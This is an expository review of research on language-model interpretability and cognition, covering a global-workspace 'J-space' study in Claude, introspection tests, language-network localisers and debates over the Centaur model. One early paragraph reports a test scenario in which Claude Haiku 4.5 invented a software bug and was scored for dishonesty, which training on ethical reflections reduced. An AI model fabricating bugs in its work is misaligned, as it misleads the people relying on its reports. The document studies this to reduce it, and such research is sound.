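Some of these losses may have a simpler explanation. Removing directions that promote words could make it harder for the model to produce words that are not in the prompt, even if its reasoning is intact. Most of the tasks it got worse at require such words, whereas most of those it could still do require choosing a label or copying from the text. The model also got worse at trivia questions, although many of them require only one step of recall. But it could still write fluent text, and this explanation doesn't easily account for the benefit of written steps, because the model has to produce the same final number with or without them.

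The researchers also derived a new training method from their account. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on reflections about ethical principles that it would give if interrupted mid-task. In a test scenario where the model had invented a software bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although no one asked it to reflect. Ablating the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

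### How close is the match to the human theory?

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They distinguish two abilities a conscious machine would need: making information globally available and monitoring itself. They think the J-space provides the first and shows early signs of the second.

They also asked for tests that the theory could have failed. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly once a stimulus is strong enough, which they call ignition. They had objected that the original draft did not show this in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues later mixed the input vectors for two countries, A and B, in sentences where either would make sense:

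mixed input = (1 − α) × vector for B + α × vector for A

In early layers, the activations changed gradually as α rose. From about 38 percent of the way through the network onward, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The theory predicts this pattern, but the result is weak evidence about the J-space in particular, because the model's full activations switched in much the same way.

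Another suggested test adapts conditioning experiments in which people apparently need awareness to connect two events separated by a gap. Claude is given sequences in which the first word determines the last. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space makes Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words come between the two, but not when they are adjacent.

The workspace's capacity is harder to compare with that of human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. About 25 lens directions are active at once, but many of them belong to the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present at any time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in a single layer.

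Other differences are clearer. The brain sustains its workspace with signals that loop back through the same circuits, while a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the J-space has no dedicated neurons, and that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

Anthropic published three commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In one, Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream, whose representations share mechanisms and affect one another. They find strong evidence for the set but not yet for the stream. The lens selects directions that strongly affect future words, so it could group representations that have little else in common, such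 as some useful for arithmetic and others for fiction. A full global workspace would also need specialised modules to broadcast to, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found clearly separate ones.

This is the most serious challenge to the workspace interpretation. The selectivity results answer part of it, because a direction that strongly affected everything should also have changed the language in which Claude continued the Spanish passage. They don't show that one mechanism controls what enters the J-space, and the researchers say they don't know how that is determined.

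### Results on open models

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the third commentary and, with two colleagues, repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda considers the main claims replicated, but the results were mixed.

| Experiment on Qwen | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Changing which item the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
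| Tasks in several languages | Replicated |
| Recall with an unstated step | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer itself worked better |
| Planning rhymes | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic with intermediate steps | Did not replicate |

The recall result matters because the lens is supposed to find the intermediate step. If swapping "Paris" works better than swapping "France", then swapping "France" may work only because its representation is similar to that of "Paris". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and that the failures on rhymes and arithmetic came from mistakes in the replication or from using a weaker model.

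*J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, applied the lens to the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the top word was "spiders" in layers 22 to 24 of 34. This shows that the readout works on a small model, but the article did not intervene on Gemma to test whether the model uses the concept. The evidence that the J-space does everything the theory requires therefore still comes mainly from Claude.

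### Access is not experience

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access-conscious if a system can use it freely for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. The experiments on Claude concern only access consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences.

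These data can't resolve the philosophical dispute over whether access is enough for experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect the apparent mystery of experience to disappear once we understand how the brain processes conscious information. Butlin and colleagues are much less sure. Scientists developed workspace theory to explain how conscious and unconscious states differ in people, so it may leave out conditions that all people meet, such as having a living body. Butlin and colleagues think the results should make us slightly more confident that language models have experiences, but they remain highly uncertain.

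When asked to describe its stream of consciousness, Claude normally used the language of feelings and sensations, but suppressing part of the J-space made its descriptions mechanical. The same thing happened when it described another person's feelings, and in fiction. The J-space therefore seems to help the model write about experience in general, so this result is not evidence that the model has experiences.

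### Can a model report its own internal states?

Dehaene and Naccache note that people can report slow, step-by-step thinking fairly well but often invent explanations for their other mental processes. Introspection is still supposed to give people privileged access, meaning that they can know things about their own states that an observer with the same outside evidence could not. If a language model has this ability, its reports should depend on its internal states and not only on the text it has read and written.

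In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can detect a concept that has been injected into its activations. To find a vector for the concept, Lindsey recorded the activations when a prompt mentioned it and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which suggests that its false-alarm rate is below about 3 percent.

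The model had to report the thought before writing the concept's name, so it could not have detected the injection from its own answer. Lindsey also checked whether the injections made the model more likely to answer yes to any question by asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and they did not produce the same effect. This is good evidence that the report sometimes depends on the internal state. But the model missed about four in five injections even at the best settings, and a vector added by a researcher may be easier to detect than an ordinary state because it is abnormal.

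In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether models can introspect on their ordinary states. They asked 21 open models questions about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the text. A match alone would be weak evidence of introspection, because any competent model can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers therefore checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model. They found no evidence of this.

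The two results are compatible. A model might have access to some of its states but not to the probabilities it assigns to sentences, much as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. The studies also tested different models, and the second did not include the large Claude models on which Lindsey had the most success.

The workspace study suggests that the two kinds of state may differ in whether they are represented in the J-space. Claude can continue a passage in the right tense without the word "past" appearing in the J-space, but the word appears when Claude is asked about the tense. Gurnee and colleagues also split each concept's representation into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, then repeated the injection test with each. Injecting the J-space part produced correct reports almost as often as injecting the lens directions themselves, while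 the remainder produced few even at much greater strength. In the workspace layers, ablating the 1 percent of attention heads that best copy J-space information between tokens reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09. Ablating the same number of random heads from those layers did not reduce it.

These rates are not comparable with Lindsey's 20 percent. The newer test measured which word the model would name after a line claiming that the model had detected a thought. This tests whether the model can identify the concept, which is easier than noticing that something is there.

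Another experiment looked for signs that a model monitors its own failures. Researchers told Claude to copy a sentence while trying not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared there in 93 percent of trials, and "damn" in 82 percent, compared with 17 and 30 percent for the version of the model without conversational training. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers cautiously interpret this as a trace of self-monitoring. But suppression failed in nearly every trial, so the words could be a response to the instruction instead of the failure. Comparing these trials with ones in which suppression succeeds would distinguish the two.

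### Does a language model have a language network?

Neuroscientists have identified a network of brain regions that responds strongly to language but much less to tasks such as arithmetic. Its exact location varies between people, so researchers find it in each person with a localiser, a short test that compares brain activity during two conditions, usually reading sentences and reading lists of made-up words. Some people with severe damage to this network lose most of their language but can still reason, which suggests that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

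If language models have a similar division, some of their units should respond more to sentences than to made-up words, and removing these units should harm language in particular. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same localiser to 18 models. They ablated the units whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to made-up words, at most 1 percent of the total. The models then did far worse on language tests, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. The selected units also matched recordings from the human language network better than random units did.

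They then tried localisers for two other abilities. One compares stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, to find units involved in understanding other minds. The other compares hard problems with easy ones, to find units involved in demanding thought. Some models had specialised units for these abilities, but the results varied considerably between models, so there is much less reason to expect language models in general to have counterparts to the corresponding brain networks.

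The localiser may also be imprecise when applied to a model. Tokenisers tend to split made-up words into unusual fragments, so a unit that is more active on sentences might be responding to common tokens rather than to grammar or meaning. The selected units may also be more active than most, which would make random units too weak a control. Better controls would use comparison units matched to the selected ones for layer and activity, and would compare sentences with scrambled versions of the same sentences.

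Even with these controls, the human evidence would be hard to reproduce in full, because its most striking part is that reasoning can survive without language. A language model receives its problems as text, so damaging its ability to read could ruin its performance on every task. The workspace experiments come closer to showing the opposite pattern, language without reasoning, since suppressing the J-space left Claude fluent but unable to answer questions with an unstated step. Psychologists look for both patterns before they conclude that two abilities are separate. So far, the evidence for the two patterns comes from different models and different kinds of ablation.

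## Should explanations of language models be constrained by models of human cognition?

The language localiser, the global workspace and the everyday-reasoning questions all came from research on people. Researchers can use such research in three ways, which are often confused. They can borrow a method, by adapting an experiment that psychologists developed for people. They can borrow a hypothesis, by testing whether a theory about people also holds for a model. Or they can impose a constraint, by accepting an explanation of a model only if it fits a theory of human cognition. Researchers can borrow a method without assuming that models work like people, and they can test a human theory on a model while leaving other explanations open. A constraint needs a stronger defence because it rules out other explanations in advance.

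### Borrowing methods

Methods are the easiest thing to justify borrowing from research on human cognition. Ku and colleagues describe one that doesn't require access to a model's activations. Experimenters ask how similar many pairs of items are, then arrange the items in a space so that the distances match the ratings as closely as possible. People judge two musical notes as less similar the further apart they are, except that notes an octave apart seem more alike again, so the best arrangement is a helix. Language models' ratings produce the same shape. This shows how the models' answers about pitch are organised, but not that their activations have that shape. The models' training text also probably includes a good deal about octaves, which may have influenced their ratings.

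Some psychological methods change when researchers adapt them for language models. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people pair words, on the assumption that people respond faster to ideas they associate closely. The version for language models instead asks them to assign words to names. GPT-4 often assigned "home", "parent" and "wedding" to Julia, and "office", "management" and "salary" to Ben, although it advised against stereotypes when asked directly whether women are poor at management. This pattern is informative, but the assumption about people's response speed doesn't automatically justify a test that counts a model's choices.

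*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* calls the assumption that connects a model's output to a human measurement a "linking hypothesis". A model may match human data closely under one linking hypothesis but not under another. For example, many researchers assume that people take longer to read words that a model gives a low probability, yet larger models don't necessarily predict reading times better.

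Experimenters also have to test people and models under comparable conditions. In one comparison, people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects across nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen no examples. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a follow-up in which models that first saw a few examples did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

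### Borrowing hypotheses

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) recommends taking candidate algorithms from linguistics and cognitive science, then testing them on a network's activations. Theories of human cognition can also suggest predictions that few people would otherwise think of. For instance, people do worse at some tasks, such as recognising a face among others that fit a similar description, when they put their thinking into words. If models resemble people in this respect, written reasoning should hurt their performance on the same tasks, even though it usually helps. Ku and colleagues report that it does for face recognition, classifying strings from an artificial grammar and learning labels with exceptions.

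Results from models may also inform theories about people. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler–Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) studies sentences like "What did Ann eat?", in which the word at the front belongs to a position later in the sentence. It finds that models handle different constructions of this kind in partly the same way, and suggests that analyzing models' internals in this way can advance linguistic theory.

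Where researchers look for hypotheses affects which ones they compare, though not whether a given hypothesis passes a fair test. If every hypothesis comes from human psychology, one of them will score best even when the model does something that no person does.

### A constraint from linguistics

In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper for the 2025 CogInterp workshop, Salhan and Voudouris argue that researchers should use only alignment maps that fit structures linguists have described, such as rules about sounds, word formation and dependencies between words. Sutter, Minder and colleagues had found that an unrestricted alignment map can match almost any algorithm to a network. Salhan and Voudouris worry that researchers who search through arbitrary maps will produce results that nobody can reproduce or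 refute.

One of their examples is a Turkish sound rule that changes *n* to ŋ, the sound at the end of "sing", before a *g* but not before a *d*. If a network has a feature that carries this rule, researchers should be able to switch the feature off where the rule applies and on where it doesn't.

| Parts of the word | Normal form | Intervention | Predicted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| sen + ge | seŋge | Switch the rule off | senge |
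| sen + de | sende | Switch the rule on | seŋde |

These predictions are specific enough to test because the hypothesis allows only one wrong form in each row, while general damage to the network could produce many. A network that had only memorised Turkish words would also be unlikely to produce "seŋde", since the rule never creates that form. The test needs a network trained on speech sounds, because Turkish spelling uses the letter *n* for both [n] and [ŋ].

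Salhan and Voudouris also discuss vowel harmony, in which the vowels of Turkish suffixes change to match the word before them. "Kitap" (book) ends in a syllable with a back vowel, so "in the book" is "kitapta", with another back vowel. Switching on a feature for back vowels should therefore leave the word unchanged, but they predict that a specific internal variable will change if the network encodes harmony. This is a weaker test unless researchers say beforehand which later variable should respond and how, because switching on any feature changes the activations by definition.

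The proposal reduces the number of algorithms researchers consider, but it doesn't solve the problem of flexible maps. The rule for *n* is still an algorithm, so a flexible enough map could match it to an untrained network too. Linguistic theory helps with this only if it also limits the map, for example by requiring the same direction to carry the rule in every word without affecting the vowels. Salhan and Voudouris go some way towards this, since they want to measure how localised a representation is and test whether it is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour.

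Another difficulty is that linguists disagree. Some phonologists explain sound patterns by rules that speakers apply in order, while others say that speakers choose the form that best satisfies a ranked set of preferences. Anyone who requires explanations of language models to fit linguistic theory has to choose a theory, and research on people has not settled which one is right.

### What a human filter might throw away

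Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to carry the one when it adds 36 and 59, so a researcher who accepted only explanations that match how people add on paper would have rejected the explanation that the evidence supported.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a related mistake, mechanistic chauvinism, which is denying that a model is competent just because it solves a problem differently from people. In their view, competence depends on how general the model's strategy is. A model that looked up sums in an enormous table would not be competent at addition, but a model that used a general algorithm would be, however strange the algorithm.

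They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, because we know those best. Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat these abilities as "investigative kinds", which researchers use to decide what to look for first, not as conditions a model has to meet. As researchers learn how a model works, they can revise these categories and may end up with some that have no human counterpart.

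This argument is aimed mainly at people who deny that models have some ability. Salhan and Voudouris are instead trying to choose between explanations that all fit the evidence. A constraint could help them do that even if it sometimes excluded the right explanation, so its usefulness depends on how often that would happen.

Differences in design and training suggest that language models may often work differently from people on some tasks. Many human strategies cope with a small working memory, a limit that transformers don't share. A language model also learns about the physical world mostly from text. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 could predict the person's false belief in the usual version, but often made mistakes on altered versions, such as one in which the bag was transparent. Many of the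 models' errors on these altered stories disappeared when the text spelled out implications, such as that people can see into a transparent bag, whereas a child's mistake on the same story might suggest trouble with understanding beliefs.

A dispute about analogies is similar. In one kind of puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the model has to change MNO in the same way. Language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles but did worse when experimenters shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. A theory of human analogy is little help here, because people can look back at the shuffled alphabet and may hardly notice that they are counting.

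### Starting from the training task

Ku and colleagues suggest starting with the task a language model was trained on, which is known for a model but not for a person, as *Embers of Autoregression* did. Researchers work out an ideal solution to that task and then examine where the model departs from it.

Logic and probability theory also provide standards that don't depend on people. For any two events A and B, coherent probabilities satisfy:

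P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Someone who gives these four probabilities as 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 is off by −0.1. GPT-4's judgements deviate from zero systematically, in much the same way as people's. Because the standard comes from mathematics, the test found this resemblance without assuming it.

But the training task doesn't determine the algorithm, as the "clock" and "pizza" networks showed. Developers also train current models in several stages with different objectives, so the ideal solution is harder to specify than for a model trained only to predict text.

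### Learning from animal psychology

Psychologists who study animals have long had to test minds that may differ greatly from ours. They call a comparison "species-fair" if it gives each species a reasonable chance to show what it can do. In the mirror test, for example, an experimenter puts a mark on an animal's body and checks whether the animal uses a mirror to find and remove it. As Millière and Rathkopf point out, an animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark.

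Researchers can look for similar obstacles in models. Millière and Rathkopf cite an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who tried to put glow sticks in jars but needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. Its initial error was therefore due to limited processing rather than an inability to solve the problem.

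Animal psychology is a better guide to testing language models fairly than to explaining their mechanisms. Animals share ancestors with us and have similar bodies and needs, which gives psychologists some reason to expect similar mechanisms in them. Language models are instead linked to us by the human writing they are trained on. That writing may well include descriptions of the experiments used to test them, a problem that animal researchers don't have.

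### Finding the parts first

Bottom-up research starts with the parts of a model and then works out what they do. Allen Newell, one of the founders of cognitive science, warned that researchers can't win by playing Twenty Questions with nature, testing one guess after another. Ananthaswamy describes how researchers at Princeton apply this warning to language models. Their method, Causal Head Gating, learns which attention heads help with a task, which interfere and which are irrelevant, so the researchers don't have to guess what each head does.

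Researchers also have to choose which parts of a model to examine. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Researchers may therefore be able to trace circuits without first training a second network to find features.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire found that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. They then sorted each neuron's strong activations by which parts of the model drove them and which parts used the result. Most neurons had a single role or a dominant one. After this sorting, AI agents ran experiments and wrote a description of each neuron. Using the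 description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

That last test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to "Colorado", the description "American states" might distinguish the passages that activate it from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. One of the Colorado neurons also has a rare second role involving "Tornado", which both descriptions would miss. A harder test was to predict the neuron's activation at every token. Tigges and colleagues put the predicted values into the model after ablating the neuron, which repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a repair could fix at most. This result applied only where the neuron was strongly active.

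So bottom-up research still uses human categories, but it brings them in later, when people, or models trained on human text, put the results into words. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron seems to have one meaning or several can depend on what we count as one concept. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that somebody has to define the variables before any causal analysis can start, and that the analysis can't validate their choice. Even so, one choice can be better than another, because descriptions of a neuron can differ in how well they predict new activations, whoever thought of them.

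To explain an ability such as addition, researchers need hypotheses about how a model's neurons work together, even if they have accurate descriptions of the individual neurons.

### Does behaving like people mean working like people?

The case for a human constraint would be stronger if models that behave like people also tended to work like people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model trained to behave like people. It is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on text versions of 160 psychological experiments, with over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the record of their session.

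The score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better, and random guessing between two options gives ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
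| A familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically assigned a 64 percent probability to the choice the person made, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models. Its activations also predicted brain activity better than Llama's did. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a model of human cognition but leave turning it into a unified theory to future research.

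*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) accuse its defenders of an "ascription fallacy", inferring a human mechanism from human-like performance. Centaur was fine-tuned to match people's choices, so we would expect a good match whatever mechanism it learned.

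Da Pelo and colleagues concentrate on a game called the two-step task. A player chooses one of two rockets. Each has a usual planet but flies to the other one 30 percent of the time. On the planet, the player chooses an alien who may hand over treasure. A player who plans ahead values each rocket as follows:

value of rocket = 0.7 × value of its usual planet + 0.3 × value of the other planet

Suppose a rocket flies to the planet it visits less often and the player finds treasure there. Someone who just repeats successful choices will take the same rocket again, whereas someone who plans will switch to the rocket that usually goes to that planet. Some people plan, some repeat and some do a bit of both, and Centaur reproduces this whole range.

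Da Pelo and colleagues give Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching behaviour on this task but only 0.17 for sharing the mechanisms in theories of human learning. Its weights don't change as it plays, its memory isn't limited to a few items, and nothing in its design computes the formula above. The last point is weak, because interventions showed that Othello-GPT kept track of a board even though nobody designed it to. Researchers could test Centaur in the same way, by replacing its internal representation of a planet's value with one from another session and checking whether its choice of rocket changes as the formula predicts.

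They also tried to match Centaur with models that had no training on human choices. Given background material about the game's rewards, five models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, not far from Centaur's 0.51. They acknowledge that they estimated these scores differently from Centaur's, so the comparison is rough. A bigger problem is that when they removed information about the current round's reward in a control experiment, the two models they retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, hardly better than guessing. Human players don't know the reward before they choose, so the earlier scores are poor evidence that ordinary models predict people as well as Centaur does.

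Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks on which it had done best, but deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer "J". Centaur did worse than before but still beat the cognitive models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. However, the input still included the earlier choices and rewards, so Centaur could have worked out the task from those. Ignoring the order to answer "J" also makes sense if the earlier choices show someone pressing other keys.

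The third condition kept only the keys that the participant pressed, and Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. Centaur had no other information about the task, so it must have used patterns in the key presses, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. A model can therefore predict people's choices better than a theory of learning does, partly by picking up habits that the theory was not meant to explain.

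Other critics looked at whether Centaur has human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur has not faced severe tests, and that it behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment because it lacks basic human constraints. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicts how long people take to make it. But Da Pelo and colleagues point out that this uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that Centaur learned from human choices, so it isn't separate evidence about Centaur's processing.

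The brain data don't change this picture much. They show that Centaur's activations contain information related to brain activity, but not that Centaur uses this information as the brain does. Centaur's improvement over Llama was also tiny for people reading sentences, with a 95 percent interval of 0.0002 to 0.013 for the increase in correlation.

Centaur's fit is therefore good evidence that human choices are more predictable than earlier theories suggested, but very little evidence that Centaur and people share a mechanism. Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products using expert ratings. They used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible strategy, in which people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. This strategy fitted people's choices much worse than Centaur did,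 so they looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the strategy did not. People had sometimes followed a reliable expert against the majority. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The revised strategy fitted as well as Centaur and was still easy to understand.

### When a human constraint helps, and how to find out

Constraining explanations with models of human cognition is most likely to help when people produced the structure that the language model has to learn, as with grammar and sound patterns. Speech and text contain the regularities that linguists describe, so representing those regularities can help a network predict speech and text. The constraint is also more useful when many explanations fit and there is little data to choose between them.

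Constraining explanations by models of human cognition is likely to mislead when the human method reflects a limit that the model doesn't share. People carry digits because they add one column at a time, while a transformer can process all the columns at once. The constraint also misleads when researchers apply it before testing, because they never find out what they excluded. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a useful safeguard for the related case of models that explain human decisions. It recommends that researchers say exactly what they are explaining and show that their evidence would not equally support a weaker claim, such as that the system predicts a choice and then makes up a reason for it.

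Researchers could measure how much a constraint helps. They could train several networks on Turkish speech sounds, list many algorithms that reproduce the networks' ordinary output, and give three teams the same data, the same kind of alignment map and the same number of attempts. The first team may use only the algorithms on the list that phonologists would recognise. The second may use any algorithm on the list, including those suggested by a bottom-up search. The third may use only a random selection from the list, with as many algorithms as the first team has. The third team is needed because any restriction makes it harder to fit noise, so the phonologists' algorithms have to do better than a random selection of the same size.

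Each team then predicts what the networks will produce after interventions on words that nobody used to fit the maps. If *y_i* is the form that a network actually produces in test *i*, the advantage of the constraint over *n* tests is:

advantage = (1/*n*) Σ [ln *p*_constrained(*y_i*) − ln *p*_unconstrained(*y_i*)]

A positive advantage is evidence for the constraint. If the constrained team gave every observed form a probability of 0.8 and the unconstrained team gave it 0.5, the advantage would be ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. The researchers should calculate the advantage separately for each network, because words tested on the same network are not independent evidence.

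Researchers should then repeat the study on a task like addition, where people and models probably use different methods. If the constraint improved predictions about Turkish sounds but worsened predictions about sums, they would know more about when to use it. They should also include an untrained network without telling the teams which one it is. A team that confidently reports a rule for Turkish sounds in that network has probably built the rule into its own map.
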